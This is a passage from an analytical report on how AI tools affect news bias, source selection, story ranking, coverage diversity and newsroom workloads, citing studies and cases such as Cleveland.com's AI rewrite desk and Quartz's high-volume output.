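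Critics reply that the centre is a political position too, and that some events deserve anger. Suppose an inquiry finds that a water company knew for two years that its wells were contaminated and told nobody. An article says the company "hid" the contamination, but a summary says it "has faced criticism over its handling" of the wells. The summary would probably pass a sentence-by-sentence accuracy check because nothing in it is false, but readers would not learn from it that the company is to blame.

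The browser audit's measure of bias leaves this question open. The instructions given to GPT-5.2 defined left-leaning text partly as framing that supports action on climate change, and counted critical reporting on a party's failures as negative. An article that set out strong evidence for cutting emissions, or for a minister's incompetence, could therefore count as biased, and a vaguer summary would count as an improvement. The ratings compare texts with the middle of American politics, but the evidence does not always support a centrist position.

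A Los Angeles Times experiment shows how an attempt at balance can go wrong. In March 2025 the paper began adding AI-generated notes called Insights to opinion pieces, including Gustavo Arellano's column calling the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim a stain on the city. The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day* reports that the AI, in a section for different views, described local accounts that treated the 1920s Klan as a response to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". The note attributed this view to others and added that it minimised the Klan's threat, but listing it there made it look like a reasonable reply to the column. The paper removed the note a day after the launch, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. It kept Insights elsewhere but dropped plans for an AI "bias meter", as reported in TheWrap's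 *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*.

Law360, a legal news service owned by LexisNexis, went further. *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered "bias" tool* (Roush, 2025) reports that from May 2025 every story had to pass through a tool that picks out sentences that should sound more impartial. Practice Source's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI "bias" detection on all stories*, a repost of a Nieman Lab report, says the tool flagged an accurate statement that a use of the National Guard was the first of its kind in 60 years. That fact may reflect badly on a president, but leaving it out would make the story less informative. In *Tell Law360 That You Want To Read News Produced By Humans*, NYC CLC, a union federation that supports Law360's journalists, complains that the tool often flags quotations and court filings as biased. The federation is a party to the dispute,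 but a reporter cannot make a judge's words more neutral without misquoting the judge.

Such tools can also appear to reduce bias when they have not. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that flags and rewrites biased sentences, and reports a 91.5% reduction in bias. That figure is the drop in the score from the same detector that flags the sentences. If the detector wrongly flagged the sentence about the National Guard, a bland replacement would still count as a reduction in bias.

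Andy Lee Roth, writing for RJI, a journalism institute at the University of Missouri, goes too far when he argues that software cannot score news for bias at all, because interpretation is part of reporting. Most editors would agree that "shameful" does not belong in a news report about the wells, and software can find the word. They would also agree that "hid" should stay if the inquiry established it. A tool that checks only the wording cannot tell these cases apart, because the difference depends on the evidence.

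The browser audit is somewhat reassuring. The researchers read a small number of summaries and found that they tended to keep substantive criticism and drop the framing around it. But Edge tended to turn an article's argument into a question, which can weaken the criticism. Nobody has counted how often each happens. The researchers could do so with the articles they already have, by sampling summaries rated as more neutral and recording whether each kept the original's main accusation and the evidence for it.

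## Which sources and stories AI brings forward

A fairly worded story can still be lopsided because of what the reporter found before writing it. Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot for background on a new abattoir and gets the company's press release and two articles that repeat it. She can write a careful, neutral story from these, and checking its wording won't reveal that residents had published their own measurements of the river. AI can also bias the news by choosing which stories readers see and by rewriting the same material for many outlets at once.

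### Sources a reporter never sees

Yu and colleagues, who found that AI versions of articles lose important details, also interviewed 16 media professionals in 2026 about how they use AI. Ten worked in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia. Their jobs ranged from editing to law, and their employers included public broadcasters, commercial newsrooms and technology suppliers.

Nine of the 16 interviewees described shortcomings in the AI tools they used for research and production. One journalist in China could not get AI to find Arabic-language information about a foundation in the Middle East. The tools also could not reach articles on WeChat, the only place where many Chinese companies publish their announcements. When the same journalist researched a subject they had covered before, the AI returned only their own earlier work. Another interviewee found that a source that looked useful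 was an obscure outlet that had reposted someone else's material.

Most of them treated such gaps as problems of accuracy or skill. They rewrote the prompt, checked original documents or did the work themselves. When an AI draft got lost in technical detail, one editor concluded, "That's obviously a prompt error". Yet many of them worried about echo chambers and the loss of shared knowledge when discussing personalised news for readers.

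Yu and colleagues argue that diversity is at stake in both cases. A tool that cannot find Arabic sources may return only correct facts and still leave out how people in the region see the foundation. A better prompt helps only if the reporter notices the gap. Using AI to audit whom a newsroom quotes would not help either, because the audit can count only people who appear in published stories. Managers may not know which tools their staff use for research. An editor at a German public broadcaster said she might use her own AI assistant at work because the approved one did not cover all her needs.

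On 31 October 2026 the researchers tested the consumer versions of GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 with questions answered in an article that CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, had published about industrial groundwater use. They asked each system how long the Böklunder plant's groundwater permit was valid and how much water it allowed the plant to extract. According to the article, the permit runs until 2042 and allows 1.3 million cubic metres a year.

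GPT-6 and Claude replied that they could not find the figures. Gemini gave wrong ones, 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres. When the researchers added the article's web address to the question, all three answered correctly. The article was public and the systems could read it, so they had failed either to find it or to select it. A reporter can supply the address only if she already knows the article exists. If a system says it can't find the figures, she at least knows to keep looking, while Gemini's answer could have led her to report about a third of the permitted amount.

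The systems also missed source material in other tests. The researchers gave them the addresses of a Facebook post by Brisbane City Council and a WeChat article and asked about each. Five of the six answers stated that the system could not open the page. In the sixth, Gemini gave an account without a source. The last question was about a study of heat waves in northern China, which gave a main estimate of 1,036 excess deaths and an estimate of 1,308 in a supplementary analysis. All three systems found the study, but none included the second figure at first. After the researchers supplied the study's address, only GPT-6 did.

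These four cases illustrate how research done with AI can leave things out, but they cannot show how often it does. Yu and colleagues did not try the same questions in an ordinary search engine, so the cases also don't show that AI misses more than older methods do.

AI can also widen a reporter's search for sources. The editor with her own assistant said journalists' routines, such as calling the same experts, are bad for diversity of perspective. Another interviewee said AI disrupted habitual thinking. Since reporters already lean on official sources, even an imperfect list of unfamiliar hydrologists could improve a story about groundwater. Yu and colleagues suggest comparing the sources journalists find by conventional means with those AI tools offer for the same task. The comparison would need to count both the sources AI adds and those it leaves out.

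### Choosing by the outlet's name

An AI tool that searches for news also has to select which articles to pass on. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outlet's name affects that selection. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. If only the text mattered, the models would have chosen each outlet about half the time. But several models strongly and consistently favoured some outlets over others, and the larger models had the strongest preferences.

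The models did not always recognise an outlet under another label. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given its name, but only 53% when given its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on labels by imitating a trusted name.

Preferring a well-known outlet can make sense when two texts say the same thing, because the publisher's record is then the only evidence of which is more reliable. An editor would use it too. But Khan and colleagues also had models choose among real articles from AllSides, a site that shows left, centre and right coverage of the same events. The models chose largely by outlet rather than by content, and telling them to ignore the source made little difference. A local paper with the best reporting on a flood could lose out to a national paper that had rewritten its story.

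Earlier researchers found that LLMs recommend left-leaning news. Khan and colleagues show that the models' preferences for particular outlets explain part of that pattern. The 12 models they tested are all old now and most are small, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

An AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, makes even more of these choices out of sight. In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) built four agents on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gave each the same search tools and 50 journalism tasks, from checking a claim to investigating conflicts of interest. One agent, which did all its work in a single model, rejected 71.7% of the sources it consulted.

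A good reporter also discards much of what she reads, so that share is not alarming in itself, but an editor would want to know what the agent rejected and why. In the designs built on ready-made software frameworks, the filtering happened inside software layers that the researchers could not inspect. One of these designs, a team of three agents acting as researcher, writer and editor, had the highest average accuracy (84.7%, against 70.6% to 76.9% for the others), but the difference could be due to chance. It is therefore a weak reason to accept a tool whose rejections nobody can inspect.

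### An editor and an algorithm on one homepage

Software was choosing stories for readers well before LLMs. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes a field experiment at a large German news site that ran from December 2017 to May 2018. The site had more than 20 million visitors a month, charged no subscription and earned most of its money from advertising.

The homepage listed about 80 articles in an order set by an editor. Each time someone opened the page, they were randomly shown either the editor's order or a version with the same top three articles but a fourth chosen by an algorithm. The algorithm estimated how likely the reader was to click on each category of news, based on the reader's past clicks and what other people were reading at the time. It then moved up an article from the most promising category, typically by about ten places.

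Across all visits, the fourth position got 1.1% fewer clicks with the algorithm than with the editor. But when the researchers compared visits by the same reader, it got about 4% more clicks with the algorithm. The results differ because the first average includes many people the algorithm knew almost nothing about, including one-time readers, who could not be included in the second comparison.

The algorithm's success depended on how much data it had on the reader. The editor's choice got more clicks from people with up to three earlier visits. The algorithm pulled ahead at around five visits, and at 50 visits it got 18.5% more clicks than the editor, with little gain from further visits. It also needed recent data. When a programming error cut it off from readers' latest clicks for six days in early January 2018, its results fell to 11% below the editor's.

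Editors did better than the algorithm when the news was surprising. The algorithm's version drew fewer clicks to politics during the unexpected turns in the talks to form a German government in early 2018, and fewer clicks to sport when German athletes won gold medals at the Winter Olympics. Past clicks are a poor guide to unexpected events, but an editor can see right away that they matter.

Editors and algorithms can therefore work well together. In the published version of their paper, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of the two could raise clicks by up to 13%, though this is a projection because they did not test that combination. Sen told Aeppel, in *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors*, that the gains in the experiment were far below the 40% or 50% some researchers had expected.

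The financial benefit would also be modest. The 2021 paper estimates that automating the whole homepage would bring the site about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, while the data scientist running the system would cost about $7,200 a month. The revenue estimate assumes that the gain at one position would hold for all the others.

None of these numbers measures the quality of the news. Suppose an algorithm replaces the editor's fourth story, a report on failing care homes, with one about a football transfer for a reader who likes football. Clicks go up, but the reader learns less about care homes. A click also shows only that a headline attracted someone, who may leave after a sentence. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service, describes clicks as incomplete proxies for attention.

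Claussen and colleagues reply that editors at the site also watched the click figures closely, and that important stories tend to be popular. Attracting clicks and covering important stories probably overlap a good deal at a site that depends on advertising. They would overlap less at a public broadcaster with a duty to cover subjects few people click on. The algorithm also chose only from articles that editors had already put on the homepage, so the experiment does not show what readers would get if software picked from everything the newsroom produced.

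### Whether personalisation narrows what people read

Claussen and colleagues also checked how many subjects each reader's clicks covered. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists normally apply to market shares:

index = 10,000 × the sum of the squared share of clicks on each subject

On an index of how concentrated a reader's clicks are, someone who clicks only on sport scores 10,000, and someone who divides clicks equally among four subjects scores 2,500. For clicks on the fourth position, the index was 6% higher when the algorithm chose the article. The average was about 7,500. For someone at that level who reads only two subjects, a 6% rise is like going from an 85–15 split to 88–12. The effect was stronger for people whose reading was already narrow, and it grew with repeat visits.

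That is a small change for one reader, but it came from a single position on the page. The average is high partly because of that design, since anyone who clicked on the fourth position only once automatically scores 10,000.

Other researchers have found that algorithms can widen the range of news. In *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018) simulated recommendations for 500 readers of a Dutch broadsheet from a pool of 21,973 articles. Every method produced a set about as diverse as the editors' choices, and using a reader's history could increase the variety of topics. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) reports that a news recommender offered more varied lists than editors did, and that people read more widely in the month after its launch than in the month before. The news changes from month to month, so the launch may not explain the whole increase.

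*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner and Leitner, 2025) used a stronger design, an experiment in which a traditional outlet mixed editors' choices with an algorithm's. Readers who got personalised content clicked more and found articles with less searching. The mix was also more varied and less concentrated on the most popular articles.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because some researchers measured the range of articles seen by all readers together, while others measured the range seen by each person. An editor's homepage shows everyone the same articles. If an algorithm instead gives gardeners more gardening and football fans more football, readers as a whole will see more of what the outlet publishes, but each person may see a smaller range of subjects.

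The algorithm's purpose matters as well. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, compared two sections of Apple News in the United States over two months. Editors picked the Top Stories, and an algorithm picked the Trending Stories, with very little personalisation. The editors used more outlets, spread their choices more evenly among them, and chose more news about policy and international events, while the algorithm chose more about celebrities and entertainment. A list of already popular stories will tend to favour those subjects, but a newsroom could set a different goal for its software.

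### Asking a language model what is newsworthy

An LLM can rank stories without click data, because an editor can describe in words what makes a story worth covering. Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* on a subject they knew well, the use of AI in newsrooms. They prompted models to search trade articles for examples of newsrooms using AI and rate each example's newsworthiness from 1 to 5, looking for timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal.

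The models were good at finding the examples. OpenAI's o3 found 72 of the 75 that the researchers had marked, with seven false alarms. The models' ratings were much less accurate. Depending on the model, between 14% and 46% of ratings matched the average human rating exactly, and between 72% and 92% came within one point. Coming within one point is easy on a five-point scale, because a model that always answered 3 would do so for every rating between 2 and 4.

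The three human raters also agreed little with one another, so the models had no settled human answer to match. Pairs of raters scored between 0.03 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

In a one-week trial, o3 read 89 new articles and extracted 274 examples. A reporter on the team who covers the subject rated 20 of the examples. The reporter agreed with half of the model's high ratings, and the model missed half of the reporter's top choices. Three of the examples that both rated highly were new to the reporter, a useful result for a tool that cost about 15 cents a run. The trial was tiny, but the errors are informative. The model overrated vague descriptions of clever technology and undervalued ordinary tools that were changing how newsrooms worked. It would be a reasonable first filter for a reporter with hundreds of articles to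 read, but a poor judge of which lead to pursue.

*Public Service Algorithm* (2025) describes a similar test, in which models scored 30 articles against the values of public-service news. For comparison, the researchers recruited 30 experienced editors, who also interpreted criteria such as "Diversity" in different ways, even with refined guidelines.

A much larger study examines how far editors' judgment can be written down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected real decisions from seven fields. For journalism, these included which press releases outlets picked up and which articles they placed on their homepages. The researchers trained some models on scores for explicit criteria and others on the texts and decisions themselves, then measured how much better the second kind predicted what people chose.

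In journalism, explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the preferences that the models could learn, which supports giving an LLM written news values. Across all seven fields, the criteria tended to fall short when work was novel, surprising or clearly written. The German algorithm also fell short of the editor on surprising stories. Models that gave more weight to the written criteria lost some of the preferences that the criteria did not express. An editor who relies on a checklist may therefore get sensible rankings on an ordinary day but miss the unusual story that fits none of the headings.

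A model trained on a newsroom's past decisions also learns its habits, good and bad. *NewsHomepages* (2025) trained models on the homepage layouts of different outlets and had each one rank policies before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, a regular source of local stories. The model trained on The Weather Channel ranked environmental policies high. If an outlet had long ignored tenants' complaints, a model trained on its homepage would probably rank them low.

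### Whether coverage becomes more alike

Critics fear that outlets using the same few models will publish much the same news. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, tested part of this fear in a simulation. They started with 104,761 articles that Danish outlets published online in 2022, before newsrooms had ChatGPT, and sorted them into 9,267 topics. In each topic they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles with AI-written ones. To make each one, a model rewrote another article on the same topic in the style of the outlet whose article was being replaced.

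To measure how alike two articles were, the researchers used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. They compared the lists with a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of list A × length of list B)

The "length" of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If each list had only two numbers, articles at (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical articles score 1, and articles with nothing in common score close to 0.

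Danish coverage was already fairly uniform, because many outlets use copy from the national news agency, Ritzau. Articles on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.838. Replacing articles with AI versions, each rewritten from a single source, made the coverage more varied with all three models tested. With half the articles replaced, the average similarity fell to 0.809 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2.

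The researchers then removed every article that relied on the agency, which left more varied coverage with an average similarity of 0.762. The same kind of AI rewriting made this remaining coverage more alike, raising similarity by 0.019 to 0.044 depending on the model and the share of articles replaced.

AI rewriting can make news stories less alike or more alike. If four newspapers print the same agency story and one of them has AI rewrite it, the four become less alike, but readers only get new wording for the same facts. If four reporters write different stories from their own interviews, and one newspaper replaces its reporter's story with an AI rewrite of a rival's, two of the four become nearly the same, and readers lose a piece of original reporting.

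The instructions also affected the results. In the standard prompt, the researchers asked for an expansive, restructured version, and removing the request to be different cut the effect on uniform coverage by about half. Asking for minimal editing left similarity almost unchanged. But in varied coverage, rewriting single articles made the news more similar under every instruction the researchers tried. The two sets of articles also differed in more than variety, because removing agency copy left fewer topics and fewer outlets covering each one.

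Johansen and Baumann kept the topics fixed and picked the articles to imitate at random, so their simulation cannot show whether newsrooms using AI would choose the same events or copy the same leading outlets. Khan and colleagues' test of outlet names gives the critics some support on this point. Models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets, so newsrooms that buy tools from different companies could still be steered towards the same sources.

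More varied text did not contain more information. Johansen and Baumann compared DeepSeek's rewrites of 1,700 agency articles with the versions journalists had produced for the same outlet. DeepSeek left out 25.4% of the named people, places and organisations, while the journalists left out 11.8%. The gap was smaller for numbers, at 14.8% against 11.3%. Similarly, Ansari and colleagues found that published passages flagged as AI-written contain fewer names than human-written ones.

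Omitting a name does not always make a story worse, since a journalist may cut a minor official for clarity, and the researchers did not judge which omissions mattered. The comparison also somewhat favors journalists, who often adapt agency copy lightly, while the model was told to rewrite heavily. But the simulated conditions that made coverage most varied also lost the most names and numbers, so some of the added variety may have come from leaving things out. A newsroom can reduce these losses by telling the model to preserve sources and figures. When the researchers did this with DeepSeek, it kept more of them, but the gain in variety nearly disappeared. With half the articles replaced, similarity in the uniform coverage fell by only 0.007 with that instruction, compared with 0.046 when they asked for a short agency-style summary.

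## Whether the time saved goes into reporting

A reporter who saves an hour with AI can call another source or write another story. She may not get to choose if her employer has cut a colleague's job and given her his beat. People who hold the third view expect AI to strengthen whatever a newsroom already does. A well-staffed newsroom that values original reporting would do more of it, and an understaffed one that depends on volume would publish more stories with less reporting in each.

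### New tools for old aims

Simon's *Rationalisation of the news* (2025) gives the fullest account of this view. Between June 2021 and January 2024 he interviewed 143 reporters, editors, data scientists and managers at 34 large publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany. He concludes that AI gives publishers new ways to pursue aims they already had. For example, newspapers wanted more subscribers long before AI, and several now use it to predict which visitors will pay and to adjust the paywall for each one.

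Simon calls this rationalisation, the sociologist Max Weber's term for the spread of efficient, predictable and calculable methods at the expense of values that nobody can count. An editor can count stories, clicks and new subscribers, but not the trust a reporter builds with a police chief over several months. If the reporter spends her spare hour on another story, her editor sees the gain the next day, while the gain from an hour with the police chief may take a year to appear or may never come.

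Simon's interviewees gave figures for things publishers can count. They estimated that AI paywalls raised the rate at which visitors subscribed by 2% to 10%, and that AI recommendations drew 10% to 30% more clicks than editors' choices. Simon could not verify these estimates, and he makes no claim about the size of AI's effects on reporting.

In CJR's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), an earlier report from the same research, Simon argues that the time saved is as likely to go to new demands as to deeper journalism. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. One British editor told him that journalists who feared for their jobs need not worry, because "We've got more journalism for you to do". Simon thinks the outcome will largely depend on managers' decisions. He expects rich international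 publishers to gain most, though in an interview, CJR's *Q&A* (2024), he adds that some small newsrooms are inventive without much money.

He interviewed no one at a local newspaper, so his research cannot show what happens in the most stretched newsrooms. Of the 143 interviews, 121 took place before 2023, when few publishers had tried drafting articles with an LLM.

### What the view predicts

If newsroom management determines the effect of AI drafting, the same tool should have different effects in different newsrooms, and changing the story target should change the effect even if the tool stays the same. Critics would expect AI drafting to do harm even in a well-run newsroom, while defenders would expect ordinary supervision to prevent harm even in a poorly run one.

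The third view can also become too flexible to test. If a newspaper publishes thin copy after adopting AI, someone can always say that it must have already cared little for reporting. A fair test requires describing the newsroom before it adopts AI, including its staff, output per reporter and share of rewritten press releases, and then predicting the effect. Russell and colleagues found heavier AI use at some small papers and under certain owners, but did not measure how much reporting those papers had done before.

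The effect of a story target is simple arithmetic:

reporting time per story = (working hours ÷ number of stories) − desk time per story

In a hypothetical example, a reporter works 40 hours a week and produces ten stories, each taking two hours of reporting and two hours of desk work. If AI cuts the desk work to 1.2 hours per story, including checking, it frees eight hours a week.

| Stories a week | Desk time per story | Reporting time per story |
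|---|---|---|
| 10, without AI | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10, with AI | 1.2 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 12.5, with AI | 1.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 20, with AI | 1.2 hours | 0.8 hours |

A reporter who saves one day in five can do her old work in 32 hours of a 40-hour week. If her story target then rises by 25%, more stories of the same kind fill the other eight hours, and she has no extra time to report each one. This is true however the hours in this invented example are divided.

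### Policies at large newsrooms

Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Accuracy*, compared how three news organisations responded to AI. Reuters, a commercial agency, published faster and increased its earnings coverage by 400%. The BBC, a public broadcaster, used Style Assist to cut a half-hour rewriting job to under five minutes and kept its human review. The Guardian, owned by a trust, rejected generative tools to protect its editorial autonomy. Jalalian Ebrahimi concludes that AI succeeds when it suits an organisation's identity, and that no single set of best practices fits every organisation.

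The comparison supports the claim that the newsroom matters, but it relies on public documents, in which organisations tend to describe themselves favourably. All three organisations are also large, so it provides little evidence about understaffed newsrooms. Reuters does not fit the simple version of the third view, because it has plenty of journalists and still used AI mainly for speed and volume, both of which its customers pay for. How a newsroom makes money may therefore predict its use of AI better than its size does.

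The BBC's figures also don't cover how journalists used the time they saved. A journalist who reformats four stories a day would save more than an hour and a half, which is enough to do an interview or reformat about 20 more stories.

*On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports a more deliberate approach among Dutch journalists. The researchers interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers between May and August 2023, from organisations including the broadcaster NOS and the newspapers NRC and De Volkskrant. They call the approach "controlled change", a phrase used by one editor-in-chief. Newsrooms wrote guidelines that they expected to revise, tried tools in small groups, and assessed the tools' weaknesses before relying on them. Staff in one newsroom drew up a wishlist for the IT department. A technology journalist objected to having AI summarise a 30-page report,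 saying, "I get paid for thinking and critically reviewing documents."

Dodds and colleagues conclude that journalists are deciding how AI is used in their work. But the interviews took place within a year of ChatGPT's launch and mostly cover intentions and early trials, so they can't show whether journalists kept that control if budgets shrank or publishers asked for more stories. One data editor welcomed the idea of using AI to test headlines on 30 articles instead of 15, which would be useful but would put the time saved into more testing rather than reporting.

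### Cleveland's rewrite desk

The Plain Dealer and its website, Cleveland.com, are a better test because their newsroom is short-staffed. It had about 400 staff in the late 1990s and now has 71, and it closed most of its suburban bureaus more than a decade ago, according to Oremus and Nover's *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*. If the third view is right, we would expect AI to bring more stories with less reporting in each.

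The newsroom worked with a developer from its owner, Advance Local, to adapt AI tools that searched websites for leads, gave feedback on copy and helped with first drafts. CJR reports that at first the tools turned up more stories than the editors had expected, and reporters spent more time typing than ever. Finding stories took less work, but someone still had to write them. Similarly, an American newsroom in Simon's study trained a system to find laws hidden inside longer bills. The system worked, which gave a reporter a new subject to cover.

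Quinn, the paper's editor, created the rewrite desk to relieve reporters of the typing. He advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025, and by mid-January 2026 Joshua Newman, a former sports reporter, was working on stories with an in-house version of ChatGPT. Reporters send Newman their typed notes and quotations. He prompts the tool to produce a draft, reviews it and returns it to the reporter for a final check. Both verify the facts, including the quotations. The desk mostly handles short, simple stories from three suburban counties, Lorain, Lake and Geauga, while people still write most of the longer ones.

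Readers can identify only some of these stories. If a reporter did little more than forward a press release or a meeting transcript, she shares the byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk", and a note says AI helped produce the article. If she gathered the material herself, only her name appears. Quinn compares AI to Microsoft Excel, whose use newspapers never disclosed. His rule makes some sense as a guide to who did the reporting, but it leaves AI drafting unlabelled in the stories where readers would most expect the reporter to have chosen the words.

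Quinn says the desk has freed an extra working day a week for each reporter and describes their jobs as "100 percent reporting", in a column quoted by Convulsions. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters produce the same number of stories a week as before. Her main example is Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County. While reporting on the state's quiet purchase of farmland for industry, Drown sat at kitchen tables listening to families talk about their land. Drown says the drafts don't look exactly as she would have written them, but that the system works if she supplies proper notes. She also told Oremus and Nover that she still outlines the story and decides what the news is.

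If Atassi is right, the third view's prediction about stretched newsrooms failed in Cleveland because the editors kept the number of stories the same, a reason the view itself supplies. But Oremus and Nover report that Quinn now expects reporters in the suburban counties to file four stories a day with AI's help. In an eight-hour day, that leaves two hours for each story, including travel, phone calls and the final check. The two accounts may describe different reporters, or four a day may be a target that reporters miss. Still, a reporter with that target would struggle to spend an afternoon at a kitchen table.

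Several of the four stories would probably be rewritten press releases, which take little time. They also cover places the paper had largely stopped covering, where the alternative may be no story at all. Drown found one of her better stories, about an overcrowded high school, through an AI tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings. That story led to a longer feature on how growth was straining a small farming community. So AI can give a reporter a lead worth following even when she has a high quota.

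Four other current and former staff members told Oremus and Nover anonymously that reliance on AI had hurt editorial quality and morale. One said that the AI stories had minimal guardrails, although the paper claimed to edit them thoroughly. Another feared that the paper would become a "content farm" and that young journalists would lose training. A third said an annual review had marked them down for using AI too little. Journalists in the Dutch interviews talked of setting the terms of their AI use themselves, but this reporter's manager had set them. Quinn replies that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies AI in journalism at Northwestern University, worries that readers will learn what happened in their community but not why it mattered.

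Atassi said in February 2026, after about six weeks of the desk's work, that its drafts contained hallucinations but that none had reached print. Maier found that people named in news stories rarely report the mistakes they spot, so Atassi's claim would be more persuasive if someone had asked the people named in the desk's stories. Nobody outside the company has measured the desk's errors, its output or the reporting time it frees.

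Quinn has since given another reason for using AI. Mahadevan and Holan report for Poynter that in April 2026 the paper posted AI-generated cartoon videos on social media without labelling them as AI, and Quinn wrote that it lacked the resources to make them any other way. He added that the measure of success was whether people watched them. The mascot videos are a minor example, but viewership is the kind of countable goal that Simon expects AI to serve.

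### Publishers that chose volume

Quartz, a business news site, is the clearest example of the high-volume model. Waugh found that one writer's name appeared on at least 52 articles on 8 October 2026, probably totalling about 20,000 words. The subjects ranged from dog breeds to drug research, and most of the articles reworked other sources. The writer had no biography or contact address on the site.

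The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025 and planned to connect it to a business that makes money from newsletters. Waugh thinks Redbrick is filling the website cheaply because search engines and social media now send fewer visitors, while the newsletters seem to contain original journalism. Quartz also released a six-part investigative podcast. The cheap articles may help to pay for the newsletters and podcast, but no published figures show this.

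At Fortune, Lichtenberg wrote seven AI-assisted stories on one Wednesday in February, according to Slashdot, which adds that he contacts companies for comment. Dividing an eight-hour day by the number of stories gives a rough ceiling on the time each could have received:

| Newsroom | Stories by one reporter in a day | Most time available per story |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland.com, suburban counties (target) | 4 | 2 hours |
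| Fortune, a busy day | 7 | 69 minutes |
| Quartz, 8 October 2026 | 52 | 9 minutes |

A reporter could interview somebody in two hours, and perhaps in 69 minutes, but one producing a story every nine minutes has time for little more than reading the draft. The ceiling leaves out colleagues' work, such as Newman's in Cleveland, and assumes that all the stories were written that day. Lichtenberg's high story count also doesn't show how Fortune as a whole uses its time. If he handles the quick company news, his colleagues may have more time to investigate, or their editors may start to expect his pace from them.

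Late in 2025, Business Insider began a month-long pilot in which AI wrote obituaries of chief executives, short political items and lottery results, overseen by editors and published under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". The editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told TheWrap in *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* that further reporting would not add much to such stories. She said that the more of this work AI does, the more time her staff have for distinctive journalism.

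The choice of stories is sensible, since reporting a lottery number takes no investigation. But Business Insider had laid off a fifth of its staff in May 2025, when its chief executive announced that the company would go "all-in on AI". The remaining staff would each have to produce 25% more to keep output unchanged. If AI saved each of them a full day a week, that would only make up for the lost staff and leave no time for extra reporting. Some of those laid off may have done work that the site no longer wanted, though, which would leave the remaining journalists some time to spare.

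The New York Times, by contrast, has an eight-person AI team that helps reporters search large collections of documents, and it forbids AI from writing articles. One of the team's engineers has shared bylines on stories about the Epstein files and President Trump's health. This fits the prediction that a rich newsroom will use AI to extend its reporting. But the Times also printed the invented Poilievre quotation, so having an AI team and rules does not guarantee that every reporter checks sources.

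### What local journalists hope to do

*They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (Cifliku and Heuer, 2026) reports how local journalists in western Germany said they would spend saved time. Between June and August 2025, the researchers interviewed ten women and 11 men with an average of 19 years' experience. They found most of the journalists through bylines on local political, health, education and economic news. In interviews lasting about 47 minutes each, the journalists first explained how they would investigate local crime using hundreds of police press releases. They then watched videos of two prototype tools collecting the releases, sorting them into a spreadsheet and drawing a crime map.

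Most had used AI for brainstorming, summaries and headlines, but few had used it to analyse data. Many felt unable to do so even with AI's help, and several said they would wait for the official annual crime figures. Five mentioned problems with checking. One described an "efficiency trap", in which verifying the output doubles the work instead of saving time.

The journalists hoped to spend more time in the future talking to people, researching local subjects in depth and investigating wrongdoing. One was glad to hand over the rewording of emailed press releases, which she did not consider journalism. Quinn makes the same case for his desk, so at least some reporters share his aim. But interviewees also wanted AI to help them collect and publish news quickly and keep up with competitors, and these goals compete for the same hours.

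The interviews cannot show which would prevail, because the journalists had not used the software and had only seen scripted videos of it working. Several doubted that AI could understand local context, and some worried that it would reinforce stereotypes in crime reporting. The study is good evidence that experienced local reporters would spend saved time on people and documents if they could choose, but managers made that choice at Quartz and Business Insider, and largely in Cleveland.

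### The missing count

Nearly everything known about where the saved time went comes from managers. Drown's examples are the main exception in Cleveland, and the complaints are anonymous. No independent count compares staffing, story numbers and original reporting at any of these newsrooms before and after they adopted AI. Russell and colleagues used articles from ten heavy users of AI to track their AI use, not to test whether they wrote more or interviewed fewer people.

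Cleveland would be a good place to start. Researchers could sample stories from the paper's archive and record how many people each reporter interviewed, how many documents she used and whether the story rested on one press release. They would also need the number of reporters and the stories each filed. A sister paper that had not set up a rewrite desk would show what was changing anyway:

effect of the desk = (change in Cleveland) − (change at the sister paper)

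As a hypothetical example, if the average story in Cleveland went from 2 interviews to 2.3 while the sister paper's went from 2 to 1.8, the desk's estimated effect would be 0.5 more interviews a story. The method works only if the two papers would have changed in the same way without the desk.

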